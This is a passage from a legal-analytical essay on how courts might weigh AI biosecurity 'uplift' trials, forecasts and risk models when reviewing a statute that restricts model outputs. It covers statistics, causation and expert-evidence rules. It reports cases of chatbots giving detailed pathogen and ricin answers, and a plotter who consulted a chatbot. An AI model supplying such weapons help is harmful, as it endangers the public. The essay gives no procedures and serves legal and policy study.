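If the laboratory trial is the state's only evidence, the state loses, because the government bears the risk of uncertainty under *Brown*. This is true even if everyone agrees that the trial was too small to detect a doubling. The state can't meet its burden by pointing out that the trial did not rule out uplift.

A careful judge would write that the state had not proved uplift, not that the models are safe. If the state loses because its evidence was inadequate, the legislature can commission a larger trial with newer models and pass the law again. But if the judge finds that models provide no uplift, developers will quote the finding for years, including in disputes about models that nobody had tested.

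A developer that wants to prove "no effect" needs more than a null result. Its expert should name the smallest increase that would matter, preferably before seeing the results, and then show that the confidence interval lies below it. Amazon's planning study treated a tenth of the scoring range as material. If a court applied that threshold to success rates, as 10 percentage points, the laboratory trial would support the developer, because its interval stops at 6.9 points. The state would answer that the interval just includes a gain of 6.6 points, which would double the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, and that nobody should ignore a doubling in the number of people who can build a virus. Statistics can't settle that argument, because it is about how much danger is tolerable.

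The developer doesn't need to prove the absence of a worrying effect to win under strict scrutiny, but it would be wise to seek that proof. If the judge applies intermediate scrutiny instead, the legislature may draw reasonable inferences from substantial evidence. A confidence interval that excludes any worrying effect would restrict those inferences much more than an underpowered null result, which is compatible with many of them.

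Companies and courts can also reasonably respond differently to the same trial. OpenAI wrote that missing a real danger when evaluating a model's risks may do far more harm than raising a false alarm. A company that takes this view should add safeguards even on weak evidence. Strict scrutiny is designed to give more weight to the opposite error, restricting speech to prevent a harm that turns out not to exist.

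This allocation of the burden gives companies little legal incentive to fund the large trials that would settle the question. Small trials are cheap and usually produce null results, which help the developer under *Brown*. Judges can reduce this problem by asking every expert who cites a null result how small an effect the study could have detected, and by giving little weight to the testimony of anyone who can't answer.

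They should be equally wary of an expert who counts studies. Suppose the models really do double the odds, and three independent trials each have 36% power to detect that effect. All three would come back null about a quarter of the time (0.64 × 0.64 × 0.64). Three null results would therefore be fairly ordinary for a dangerous model, and the count alone would not be strong evidence of safety. Combining the data from the three trials, using a method chosen in advance, would be far more informative than counting them.

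### When results differ between kinds of task

The state can cite at least one clearly positive result, the question-answering study by Zhang and colleagues, in which models roughly quadrupled novices' odds of a correct answer. The developer can cite the null result from the laboratory study. Both teams tested novices with models from about the same period, so a judge may reasonably ask whether one of the results must be wrong.

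The models probably helped more with answering questions than with finishing laboratory work. The odds ratio was 4.16 in the question-answering study and about 0.8 on the laboratory trial's main outcome, and chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. If the true effects were equal, a gap that large would arise only about 2% of the time, according to a rough calculation that treats both estimates as sound.

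*From Protocol to Pipette* calls the studies "complementary, measuring different things". On this view, Zhang and colleagues measured knowledge and planning, Hong and colleagues measured physical work, and AI is removing the barriers to knowledge faster than the physical ones. This view is broadly right, and the state's expert can use it to defend both results without contradicting herself.

But it does not let her add them together. Participants in the laboratory trial also had to find out what to do, so the trial tested both information and physical work. If better answers led directly to finished work, people with models should have finished more often. Perhaps the models' answers about assembling DNA were too poor, the physical work was too hard, or the trial was too small to show the benefit. The state can't tell a judge which explanation is right without further evidence.

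Whether the studies conflict therefore depends on what the expert claims. The laboratory trial doesn't contradict the claim that models help beginners answer biology questions. But if she says that models help beginners produce a virus, the question-answering study gives her little support, and the only large trial to test that claim did not confirm it.

Chance could explain the difference in results between any two laboratory trials so far that tested similar people, models and tasks. The Los Alamos pilot had five people in each group, so almost any result there would have been compatible with what Active Site found.

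*From Protocol to Pipette* also identifies a situation neither study tested, in which a beginner designs an experiment with a model's help and has trained staff or a commercial automated laboratory carry it out. Most of the physical barriers Hong and colleagues observed would then disappear, and evidence about planning would matter much more. A state that relied on this route would need a trial in which beginners send their designs to such a laboratory and researchers count how many of the designs work. It would also have to show that the laboratory would accept a dangerous order.

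## From measured uplift to realized harm

Uplift trials measure success on harmless tasks, but the state must persuade a judge that such success leads to attacks. No ethical experiment can test that link. "You can't test biology end to end," Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at the research organization RAND, says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*. In an October 2026 interview with RAND, she called getting information from a model "one small step" on a long pathway with technical, operational and motivational barriers. Lawyers will have to argue about those barriers using the history of real attacks, arithmetic and expert forecasts.

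### What past attacks show

Successful biological attacks are extremely rare. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, remain the deadliest biological attack in modern US history.

Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its biological program killed nobody. In 1993, members sprayed anthrax bacteria from a building in Tokyo, but they used a vaccine strain that does not make people ill. In 1995, the cult released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people by Transformer's count and 13 by The Irish Times'. The attackers had planned to spread the sarin as an aerosol but instead let the liquid leak onto the floors of trains. According to Transformer, the original plan could have killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands.

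Attempts to poison people with ricin, a toxin from castor beans, have been even less successful. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) cites an Indian defense institute's count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents since the late 1970s. None caused mass casualties, because the perpetrators generally produced crude, impure preparations.

Both sides can use this history. The state would argue that Aum and the ricin plotters wanted to kill but failed because they lacked skill, which a good adviser provides. A developer would reply that US universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, and almost none of those graduates ever attack anyone. Steph Batalis of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that having the skills "doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon". If attacks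 are rare mainly because few people want to commit them, teaching more people the skills would add less risk than the state fears.

The two arguments are compatible because the skills and the intent have mostly belonged to different people. The state's best theory is that a model could give the skills to people who already have the intent. But Aum is an imperfect example of this, since the cult had its own scientists.

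### Has AI helped anyone carry out an attack?

As of mid-November 2026, there appears to be no public report of investigators tying a completed biological or chemical weapons attack to help from an AI model. Transformer reported in February that no AI-enabled biological attack had happened. In October, Ken McCallum, head of the British security service MI5, described AI's potential to change the danger from bioweapons as "not yet realised", according to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*. He also said it was the form of AI misuse he gave the most weight.

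Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* makes a narrower claim than these statements. It finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started or run a bioweapons project by itself, which would be true even if a chatbot had helped human attackers.

The closest known case is a ricin plot that police in the Indian state of Gujarat disrupted in November 2025. Rediff's *NIA charges Hyderabad doctor among 3 in ISIS bioterror conspiracy case* (2026) reports that India's National Investigation Agency has charged three people with planning mass poisonings for the Islamic State and accuses one of them, a doctor, of turning his home into a secret ricin laboratory. According to Alexe, the doctor researched materials and suppliers with ordinary search engines and at least one public chatbot, and investigators concluded that he had failed to isolate any ricin. Digi24's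 *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, summarizing a Guardian article, says it is unclear whether the AI tools' answers contributed anything.

If the allegations are true, the state could use the case to show that a would-be attacker will turn to a chatbot. But the case is poor evidence of uplift, because nobody knows how far the doctor would have got with the search engines alone.

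There is better evidence that violent people use AI in general. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *"Tell me how to make a bomb"* (2026) identifies at least eleven plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. It also describes interviews in which militants from the Nigerian group Boko Haram said they used chatbots to make their explosives more powerful. But explosives, which the example statute doesn't cover, are easier to make than biological weapons.

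Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions* summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation in which experts reviewed users' ChatGPT conversations about spreading pathogens and producing ricin. The experts judged some answers accurate and simple enough for someone with high school biology to follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report them to US law enforcement. According to Mediafax's *WSJ*, another summary of the same investigation, people familiar with such requests to several chatbots could not tell whether the users were trying to make weapons or testing the software. A state could cite the conversations to show that people can get detailed answers, but they are very weak evidence of the users' intent.

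The fact that no catastrophic attack has happened, which a developer will emphasize, is weak evidence that AI models are safe. If the models had raised the annual chance of a deliberate epidemic to 1%, which would be alarming, the chance of seeing no such epidemic in four years would still be about 96% (0.99⁴). We would therefore expect to see no attack whether or not the models are dangerous. Smaller plots provide a somewhat better test because they happen more often, but ricin incidents have averaged slightly less than one a year, so even a doubling would take years to detect.

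### Multiplying along the chain

An attacker must complete every step from getting information to releasing an agent, so the chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step, given that the attacker has completed the earlier ones.

Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate from the laboratory trial was that models multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.42. Suppose the same gain applied to three steps, with invented starting chances:

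| Step | Internet alone | Internet and model |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a workable plan | 20% | 28.4% |
| Doing the laboratory work | 10% | 14.2% |
| Releasing the agent effectively | 10% | 14.2% |
| All three | 0.20% | 0.57% |

If the model raises the chance of success 1.42-fold at each of the three stages (planning, laboratory work and release), the overall chance rises about 2.9-fold (1.42 × 1.42 × 1.42). If it helps only with the laboratory work, the overall chance rises 1.42-fold, to 0.28%. The state's expert will prefer the first calculation and the developer's expert the second, but the trial did not measure attack planning or the release of an agent.

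The multiplier could be close to 1 if the real bottleneck is materials or intent, as a third expert might argue, but the fact that few people get hold of materials is not enough to show this. If only 1% do, and the model makes them 1.42 times as likely to succeed in the laboratory, the overall chance still rises 1.42-fold, though from a very low level.

The multiplier falls close to 1 when the people who get past the bottleneck don't need a model's help. Suppose only trained scientists can obtain the materials, and 95% of them could already do the laboratory work. A perfect model could raise their success rate only from 95% to 100%, or about 1.05-fold. The multiplier is also close to 1 if intent is the bottleneck and the few people who seriously want to attack are already skilled. If order screening stopped everyone from getting materials, the chance of success would be zero with or without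 a model.

The laboratory trial gives some reason to doubt the threefold compounding, because its main outcome was a combination of three tasks. If models had multiplied success by 1.42 on each task, the combined success rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 19%. The observed rate with models was 5.2%, and the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the ratio was 2.62, slightly below the 2.9 expected from compounding.

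Success on the different tasks was also correlated. In the internet-only group, 18% of people assembled the DNA and 12% produced the virus, which required growing cells first. If the two were independent, about 2% would have done both, but 6.6% did, evidently because some people were more capable across tasks. People who complete the early steps of an attack would probably be unusually able too, so an average gain measured among all novices may not apply to them.

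Compounding also magnifies uncertainty. The 95% range for the 1.42 estimate runs from 0.74 to 2.62. If the same true effect applied at all three steps, the overall multiplier could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 18, so an expert who presents 2.9 without that range overstates its precision.

### The doubling-of-risk formula

Lawyers who have handled toxic tort cases, in which people sue over illnesses they blame on a drug or chemical, may reach for a familiar formula:

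Share of cases due to the exposure = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

The risk ratio (RR) here is the rate of illness among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people. If 20 in every 1,000 exposed people get a disease, compared with 10 in every 1,000 unexposed people, the RR is 2. About 10 of the 20 exposed patients would have become ill anyway, so the chance that the exposure caused any one patient's illness is 50%. A civil plaintiff usually has to prove that causation is more likely than not, so some courts look for an RR above 2.

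If people with models carried out attacks at 1.42 times the rate of people without them, about 30% of the attacks by people with models (0.42 ÷ 1.42) would be attributable to the models, and the other 70% would have happened anyway. With the compounded ratio of 2.9, the attributable share would be about 65%. The state's figure can therefore fall above or below the 50% threshold, depending on how many steps its expert assumes the model helps with.

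If the state's lawyer entered a ratio of test scores into the formula, the result would be meaningless. For example, Anthropic's planning trial with Claude Opus 4 produced a ratio of 2.53, which the formula would turn into 60%. But the formula needs rates of an event that either happens to a person or doesn't, and that event has to be the injury in question. A test score in this ratio is an average number of points on a scale that somebody designed.

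Suppose people with the internet alone averaged 20 points and people with the model averaged 50.6. If the graders had given everyone 20 extra points for completing the form, the averages would have been 40 and 70.6. The ratio would have fallen from 2.53 to about 1.77, and the "share caused by the model" from 60% to 43%, although the plans had not changed. Odds ratios, such as the 4.16 in Zhang and colleagues' study, also do not belong in the formula when the outcome is common enough for odds and rates to differ.

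Even the 1.42 estimate measures success on laboratory tasks, not attacks, so the 30% figure is only an illustration. The formula can also miss cases in which an exposure makes an outcome happen sooner. For example, models helped novices grow cells sooner, and some of those novices would eventually have succeeded without them. Whether a model "caused" an attack that would otherwise have happened a month later depends partly on how the law defines cause.

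A risk ratio below 2 would not necessarily defeat the example statute. The 50% threshold helps courts decide whether a particular defendant should pay for a particular illness. The statute is meant to reduce a danger to the public, and a factor behind 30% of mass-casualty attacks would be well worth removing. *Brown* does not mention the formula, but the state can't use the formula to turn an uplift study into proof of harm, because nobody has measured the risk ratio it requires.

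### What forecasters inferred from the laboratory trial

No trial could measure the danger of a major outbreak, so the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked people to estimate it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). Participants forecast the laboratory trial's results and estimated that danger, then repeated the exercise three months later, when they knew the results.

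Most forecasters had overestimated how much the models would help. Virologists were the least accurate. Their median forecast was that 30% of novices would finish the core tasks with the internet alone and 40% would with models. Superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%, much closer to the actual 6.6% and 5.2%, though they too expected the models to help. A developer could use these results to question a virologist who testifies about what amateurs can do. But the groups of forecasters were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

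The forecasters then estimated the chance that people would cause, deliberately or by accident, an outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate was 0.3% before they saw the null result from the only large laboratory trial. Of the 65 who answered again afterward, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

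FRI also asked about a hypothetical repeat of the trial with 2026 models. The median forecast rose from 0.3% to 0.7% when forecasters assumed that 25% of the model group and only 5% of the internet group finished the core tasks. The claim that a fivefold uplift would accompany a doubling of human-caused outbreaks comes from this result.

The state will find that claim useful, but it concerns a hypothetical trial result that the forecasters did not expect. Their median prediction for the model group was 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030, well below 25%. The forecast also covers laboratory accidents, which have little to do with whether a novice learns to make a weapon from a chatbot.

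The forecasters also did not say that the uplift would cause all of the extra risk. In a world where chatbots made novices five times as successful, specialized biological software would probably have improved too, and some of the added danger would come from that. Evidence of the uplift can therefore justify a higher estimate of risk without showing that chatbots caused the whole increase.

The claim suggests why harm need not rise in proportion to uplift, since a large effect on one group can produce a much smaller effect on the total. The numbers would make sense if about a third of the original 0.3% came from people like the trial's novices. Multiplying that third by five gives 0.5%, and adding the unchanged 0.2% gives 0.7%. The forecasters may have reasoned quite differently.

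### Turning a trial result into expected deaths

Luca Righetti, who helped run the laboratory trial, has published a more detailed attempt to connect uplift with harm. His report for the nonprofit GovAI, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), considers only lone attackers or very small groups trying to start an epidemic. He estimates how many people there are at different levels of training, how many could make a virus, how many would be caught or fail for other practical reasons, and how many would try in a given year. He then estimates that an attack would have about a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, and that such an epidemic would kill about 2.5 million people.

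Righetti asks what would happen if AI models enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped attackers produce satisfactory plans. He estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Six subject experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work estimated a somewhat smaller rise, from 0.1% to 0.6%.

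These are probably the best numbers the state could put before a judge, because Righetti gives his reasoning at each stage and a critic can change any assumption and see how the estimate changes. His report also went through double-blind peer review. But his estimate of 12,000 added expected deaths applies only if models pass his thresholds and nobody adds further safeguards, so it does not show that today's models have added those deaths. No published trial has found a 10-point gain in making viruses. In the laboratory trial, which used a simpler virus, the upper limit of the confidence interval for the core tasks was 6.9 points.

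A cross-examiner should also question Righetti's assumption that access to better help would double the share of graduates who try to make a virus each year, from about 0.03 to 0.06 per million. The assumption is reasonable, since people are more likely to attempt things that look possible, but no uplift study measures whether better help leads more people to try. Without that doubling and a similar one for people with no science degree, his final risk estimate would fall by somewhat less than half, according to a rough calculation from his central estimates.

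His ranges are very wide, from 0.02% to 1.4% a year for the baseline chance and from 0.15% to 13% with AI help. Much of the uncertainty comes from factors the two scenarios share, such as how often an attack becomes an epidemic. If that figure is too high, it is too high in both, and the model's help could still multiply the risk. This weakens the objection a developer would raise, that the two ranges overlap, but the size of the danger remains uncertain.

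### How much a forecast proves

Forecasts are better evidence than vague warnings because the expert gives a number that opposing counsel can examine. They can also show a court which assumptions matter most. But they remain opinions about events nobody has observed, and in *Otto* Judge Grant refused to let the opinions of professional bodies substitute for evidence. A state that offered FRI's survey as proof of causation could expect a court to reject it for the same reason.

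Forecasters also disagree widely. In FRI's first survey, the middle half of the estimates for a 2028 outbreak ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares forecasts of an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of the population by 2030. Domain experts put the chance at 1.22% and superforecasters put it at 0.25%. Under *Brown*, the state bears the risk of this uncertainty.

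The estimates in FRI's second survey were much closer together. Parry and colleagues suggest that respondents moved toward consensus because they had seen the trial's results and each other's forecasts. Respondents who have read each other's answers are not independent, so a judge should not treat their agreement as 65 separate confirmations.

Such forecasts are also difficult to check. Righetti mentions a 2005 survey in which experts gave a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. No single outcome could prove a 50% forecast right or wrong. The laboratory trial was a rare chance to check biosecurity forecasts against a result, and most people overestimated how much the models would help. Superforecasters predicted the trial more accurately, but they may not be better at predicting an epidemic.

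Lawyers should also check what forecasters knew when they made their estimates. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert raised their estimate of the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%, assuming models would gain several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The laboratory trial later cast doubt on how well such tests predict what novices can do, so an expert who cites the 1.5% figure should be ready to say whether the trial would have changed it.

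### Why a small rise might be enough

The state's best argument still rests on expected deaths, and Righetti's figures show that even a small rise in risk could matter. On Righetti's central estimate, a successful epidemic attack would kill 2.5 million people. If AI models raised the annual chance of such an attack from 0.15% to 0.20%, expected deaths would rise by 1,250 a year (0.0005 × 2,500,000). The risk ratio would be only 1.33, well below the toxic tort threshold, and no affordable trial would reliably detect the difference between the two groups.

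Defenders of the example statute can add that better evidence might not come until the first attack. McCallum said many terrorists "would dearly love" chemical, biological or radiological weapons but have not found them easy to get. If that difficulty has protected the public, a legislature has good reason to preserve it.

The argument from expected deaths is a convincing reason for companies to add safeguards and for governments to require DNA screening, but it is less convincing as proof under strict scrutiny, even if a judge accepts that increased risk can count as a harm. The rise in risk from 0.15% to 0.20% is an assumption, and its defenders would need evidence that the true change is not zero. A state relying on expected deaths should therefore first prove uplift on a step that matters, and use the size of the disaster only to explain why a modest uplift is serious.

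### The criminal in between

Participants in an uplift trial attempt the task because the researchers asked them to. Outside the trial, a chatbot's answer harms people only if someone decides to commit mass murder, and the trial doesn't measure how often that happens. A developer will argue that this person, not the model, causes the harm.

Supreme Court precedent gives the developer considerable support. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court struck down parts of a federal ban on "virtual" child pornography, images made without real children. The government argued that such images encouraged pedophiles to abuse children. Justice Kennedy called the causal link "contingent and indirect", because the harm depended on "some unquantified potential for subsequent criminal acts". A year earlier, in *Bartnicki v. Vopper*, the Court had protected a radio host who broadcast a phone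 call that was illegally recorded without his involvement. Justice Stevens wrote that it would be "quite remarkable" to suppress a law-abiding person's speech to deter someone else's crime.

Each additional step required for harm to occur strengthens the developer's argument against direct causation. The user must want to attack, choose a biological weapon over a gun or a truck, believe the model's answer, obtain materials, and persist through months of failure without being caught. The state has experimental evidence about only a few of these steps, and a user who carries them out is already breaking several serious laws.

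The state replies that instructions work differently from images that might encourage a crime. In *Free Speech Coalition*, the government feared that speech would give people a motive, which is hard to separate from everything else in their lives. The example statute targets speech that gives people the means. Someone who already wants to release a pathogen but can't make one may need only instructions from the speaker. Under ordinary tort law, too, a criminal's choice does not always break the chain of causation. If an act is careless because of the danger that someone will commit a crime, that crime does not excuse the careless person.

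*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) is the state's most helpful case. A man killed three people after studying a manual for contract killers, and the Fourth Circuit let the victims' relatives sue the publisher even though the killer had made his own decision to kill. But the publisher had conceded, for that stage of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book. An AI company would not concede that, and the example statute does not require intent. *Bartnicki* also left room for rare cases in which the government may restrict one person's speech to deter another's crime, and the state could argue that mass-casualty weapons present such a case.

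The state may answer Kennedy's word "unquantified" by offering Righetti's model to supply the missing number. A judge should ask which parts of the model anyone has measured. Researchers can measure how many novices succeed at a laboratory task, and historians can count past plots. But the number of people who would attack if they had better help is still mostly a guess, and no uplift trial, however large, can improve that guess.

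Evidence about real plotters could improve the inference from measured uplift to realized harm. If the Indian ricin case goes to trial and the doctor's chat records become public, they may show what he asked, what the chatbot told him, and whether its answers helped him overcome obstacles that search engines had not. One case would not prove how common such people are, but it would at least provide evidence about a real attacker instead of an imagined one. The developer will also want to cite the records if they show that the chatbot's answers were wrong or that the doctor ignored them.

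## Getting uplift studies admitted and relied on

A judge decides whether to consider a study (admissibility) and, if so, how much it proves (weight). In a challenge to the example statute, the judge would probably admit most competent uplift studies, but persuading the judge that they prove what the state needs to prove would be much harder.

### Facts about the parties and facts about the world

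Adjudicative facts are those that concern only the parties to the case, such as whether the developer's model gives detailed help with a listed agent and whether its filters catch requests for that help. The state has to prove these facts with testimony and documents that are admissible under the rules of evidence.

Whether AI models make beginners more capable in a laboratory is a question of legislative fact, meaning that the answer doesn't change from one lawsuit to the next and bears on whether the law is valid. Judges have long accepted legislative facts from almost any source. In *Muller v. Oregon* (1908), Louis Brandeis defended a limit on women's working hours with a brief of more than 100 pages, mostly extracts from reports by factory inspectors, doctors and others whom nobody had cross-examined.

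There are decent reasons for this looseness. Legislatures don't follow the rules of evidence when they hold hearings, so it would be odd to strike down a law because its supporters relied on hearsay. A constitutional ruling also affects people who had no part in the case, so it shouldn't depend on which exhibits one lawyer filed. Federal Rule of Evidence 201, which limits the facts a judge may accept without proof, expressly does not apply to legislative facts.

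A study can reach the judge without anyone questioning the people who ran it. Justice Scalia raised roughly this objection in *Brown* about the articles Justice Breyer had found with the library's help. Since the state carries the burden of proof, it should present its main study through a witness who can answer questions, and offer the other studies as background.

Uplift becomes partly a fact about a party if a developer argues that the statute is invalid as applied to its own product because that product gives no uplift. The ordinary rules of evidence then apply more strictly, and a study of other companies' models is weaker evidence.

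### The injunction hearing and the trial

The developer will probably ask for a preliminary injunction, an order blocking the law while the case continues. To get one, it must show, among other things, that it is likely to win and that it would suffer irreparable harm without the order. Judges generally treat even a brief loss of speech rights as irreparable, so the ruling depends mostly on whether the developer is likely to win.

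The state bears the same burden at the preliminary injunction stage as at trial. The Supreme Court applied this rule to the federal government in *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), a challenge to a law against online material harmful to minors. The developer can therefore win the injunction without an uplift study of its own.

The Supreme Court observed in *University of Texas v. Camenisch* (1981) that judges usually decide preliminary injunction motions with less formal procedures and less complete evidence than a trial requires. Most appeals courts let the judge consider hearsay, and the parties often file written declarations instead of calling witnesses. Judges will usually admit a preprint attached to an expert's declaration.

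Time is a bigger problem for the state. A judge may hear the motion within weeks, whereas the Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year. A state that starts its research when the developer sues won't have results to file in time for the hearing.

At trial, witnesses testify in person and the other side cross-examines them. Before trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through discovery. A developer may have run uplift studies that it never published, and the state can ask for the raw scores and the emails about them. This gives a state with little public evidence good reason to want a trial, and the developer good reason to try to win before one.

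A suit that seeks only an injunction normally has no jury. Appeals courts have allowed judges more latitude in such cases, because the rules on expert testimony exist largely to protect jurors from unreliable experts. A judge sitting alone can hear doubtful testimony and then disregard it, but she must still find testimony reliable before relying on it.

### Studies finished after the law passed

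A state may have passed the example statute based on a few planning studies and obtained a good laboratory trial a year later. Whether that trial can count as evidence for the statute is less settled than either side will claim.

The Supreme Court has considered evidence produced after a law was passed. When the *Turner* case about cable rules returned to it in 1997, the Court applied intermediate scrutiny and examined what Congress had known, then what the parties had added in the trial court. In *Playboy*, under strict scrutiny, Justice Kennedy found almost nothing in the legislative record and went on to examine the trial evidence. He added that the government need not compile a 10,000-page record, but must present "more than anecdote and supposition".

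A developer will cite stricter cases. In *Shaw v. Hunt* (1996), a case on race and voting districts, the Court required a legislature to have a strong basis in evidence before acting. In *Kennedy v. Bremerton School District* (2022), the Court said a government's justification for interfering with First Amendment rights must be genuine, not something its lawyers invented for the lawsuit.

On the most sensible reading, a later study can confirm the legislature's reason but can't supply a new one. If the legislature said it feared amateurs, and the only positive trial to appear afterward tested biologists with doctorates, the developer would argue, with some justification, that the state had changed its theory. A state that wants later studies to count should also accept later null results as evidence.

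### What Rule 702 asks

At trial, the state's expert has to satisfy Federal Rule of Evidence 702. The text in the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023) puts the burden on whoever calls the expert. That side must show that it is more likely than not that:

- her specialized knowledge will help the judge or jury;
- she has enough facts or data;
- her principles and methods are reliable;
- her opinion reflects a reliable application of them to the case.

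The current wording took effect in December 2023, after six years of committee work that Capra (2024) recounts in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*. The amendment put the words "more likely than not" into the rule because many judges had been letting juries decide questions that the judges should have decided themselves. It also tightened the last requirement to stop experts with sound methods from overstating their conclusions. In one earlier case, an expert testified to a phone's precise location when the technology could only place it within a general area.

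Rule 702's "more likely than not" standard applies to the reliability of the testimony, not the truth of the state's claim. According to the committee notes in the U.S. Code, the party offering an expert doesn't have to prove that the expert is right, and judges have rarely excluded experts. So every expert the state calls could satisfy Rule 702, and the state could still lose under *Brown*.

These are federal rules. Some state courts still ask mainly whether specialists generally accept a method, which was the usual federal test until 1993.

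A judge who wants help with the science may consult the Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, Fourth Edition* (2025), which is not binding. The Center dropped the manual's chapter on climate science in February 2026 after more than two dozen Republican-appointed attorneys general objected, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Cuts Climate Part of Science Manual After Backlash* (2026). The National Academies, its co-publisher, removed the chapter from their website in August, as Zraick (2026) reports in *Top Science Body Deletes Climate Chapter From Judges' Manual*. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) has complained that scientists with ties to plaintiffs' lawyers drafted other parts. A lawyer citing the manual should also cite the underlying cases, in case the judge distrusts it.

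### The Daubert factors and the laboratory trial

The manual's chapter on experts, the National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), traces the modern rule to *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Parents claimed that Bendectin, a drug for nausea in pregnancy, had caused their children's birth defects. The Supreme Court told trial judges to check for themselves whether scientific testimony is reliable, and suggested five factors to consider: testing, peer review, error rate, standards and controls, and general acceptance. Judges can weigh them flexibly, and an expert doesn't need to satisfy them all.

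The Active Site trial does well on most of them. Hong and colleagues registered a falsifiable prediction, and the results did not support it. They have released their analysis code, so an opposing expert can rerun the analysis. An independent statistician assigned participants to groups using a public source of random numbers, with the settings registered beforehand. The researchers changed their main statistical test after registering the trial, but before they knew who was in which group, and the new test suited small numbers better.

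A judge should hear both of the trial's error rates. Its design allowed a 5% chance of a false alarm, but its chance of missing a real effect was much higher.

Scientists generally accept randomized trials as a way to find causes, but they don't agree on how much improvement should worry anyone. Hong and colleagues note the lack of consensus on what counts as meaningful uplift for a novice. The word "uplift" is also disputed, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoids it as a main label because it implies an improvement that the evidence may not show. An expert would do better to say "the difference in success rates", which is also harder to attack on cross-examination.

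### From mice to people, and from novices to attackers

*General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) should worry the state's experts most. Robert Joiner, an electrician, blamed his lung cancer on industrial chemicals called PCBs. His experts relied partly on a study in which infant mice developed cancer after researchers gave them PCBs. But the mice had received massive doses, they developed a different cancer, and nobody had reproduced the result in adult mice or any other species. The experts also cited four studies of people. Two found no statistically significant connection, the third didn't mention PCBs, and the workers in the fourth had been exposed to other carcinogens.

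The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the experts. It said there was an "analytical gap" between their data and their conclusion, and that they had offered little but their own authority to connect the two.

An expert who reasons from the Active Site trial to a real attack faces a similar gap. The participants were somewhat like students in a lab class with a goal but no teacher, and the virus they made was harmless. Because the models' safety filters were off, the participants may also have received more help from the models than the public does, the equivalent of a larger dose in *Joiner*.

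In one respect the state is better off than Joiner was. His experts had to assume that a chemical works alike in mice and men, whereas the trial tested people on skills that some dangerous work also requires. A virologist could explain the overlap without much controversy. The difficulty comes with each further claim:

| What the expert wants to say | Her support | Likely ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 models helped novices answer biology questions | A controlled comparison with a clear difference | Admissible |
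| Those models probably helped novices grow human cells | A suggestive result on one task of several | Admissible if she explains its weaknesses |
| Models help an amateur make a dangerous virus | A null result with a harmless virus | Exclusion likely without other evidence |
| The forbidden answers make an attack more likely | No direct measurement | Exclusion likely unless she can support every further step |

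Judges ask how much exposure occurred, as well as whether it can cause harm. In *McGill v. BP* (2020), a worker who helped clean up the Deepwater Horizon oil spill blamed the chemicals for his illness. His expert had studies showing that such chemicals can damage the lungs, but didn't know how long the worker had spent cleaning up oil or how much dispersant he had been exposed to. The Fifth Circuit upheld the exclusion of the expert's testimony. An uplift expert who doesn't know how much detail the public version of a model gives, or how often people seek it, would be in a similar position.

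The state could try to close the gap by combining different kinds of evidence. Justice Stevens argued in his *Joiner* dissent that the majority had rejected the studies one at a time, when scientists weigh them together. The First Circuit later took a similar view in *Milward v. Acuity* (2011), a case about benzene and leukemia. Critics think this lets an expert draw a strong conclusion from weak pieces of evidence. Schachtman Law, a lawyer's blog, for instance, accuses *Milward* of credulity toward "dodgy causal claims".

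Combining evidence seems right for biosecurity, where no single experiment could cover every step, but only if the expert explains how much weight she gives each study and addresses those that weaken her conclusion. Courts have excluded experts who relied on one study and ignored the others without good reason. The state could also divide the testimony among several witnesses. The committee notes allow a witness to teach general principles without applying them to the case, so a virologist could explain which skills dangerous work requires, a historian why past plots failed, and a statistician what the trials found. The judge will still notice if nobody can connect their testimony.

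The same rule restrains the developer. An expert who testifies that the trial proves models harmless has overstated it just as badly.

Forecasters and security officials must also pass this test. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court applied the reliability requirement to every kind of expert, including a tire examiner who relied on his experience. An expert may draw on experience if she explains how it leads to her opinion. That is hard to do when estimating the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic, because nobody has experience of one. When Gupta and colleagues asked two expert panels about the same biological plans, the average estimates of mass casualties differed more than sevenfold, so a judge could reasonably ask which panel's method was reliable.

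### Preprints and funding

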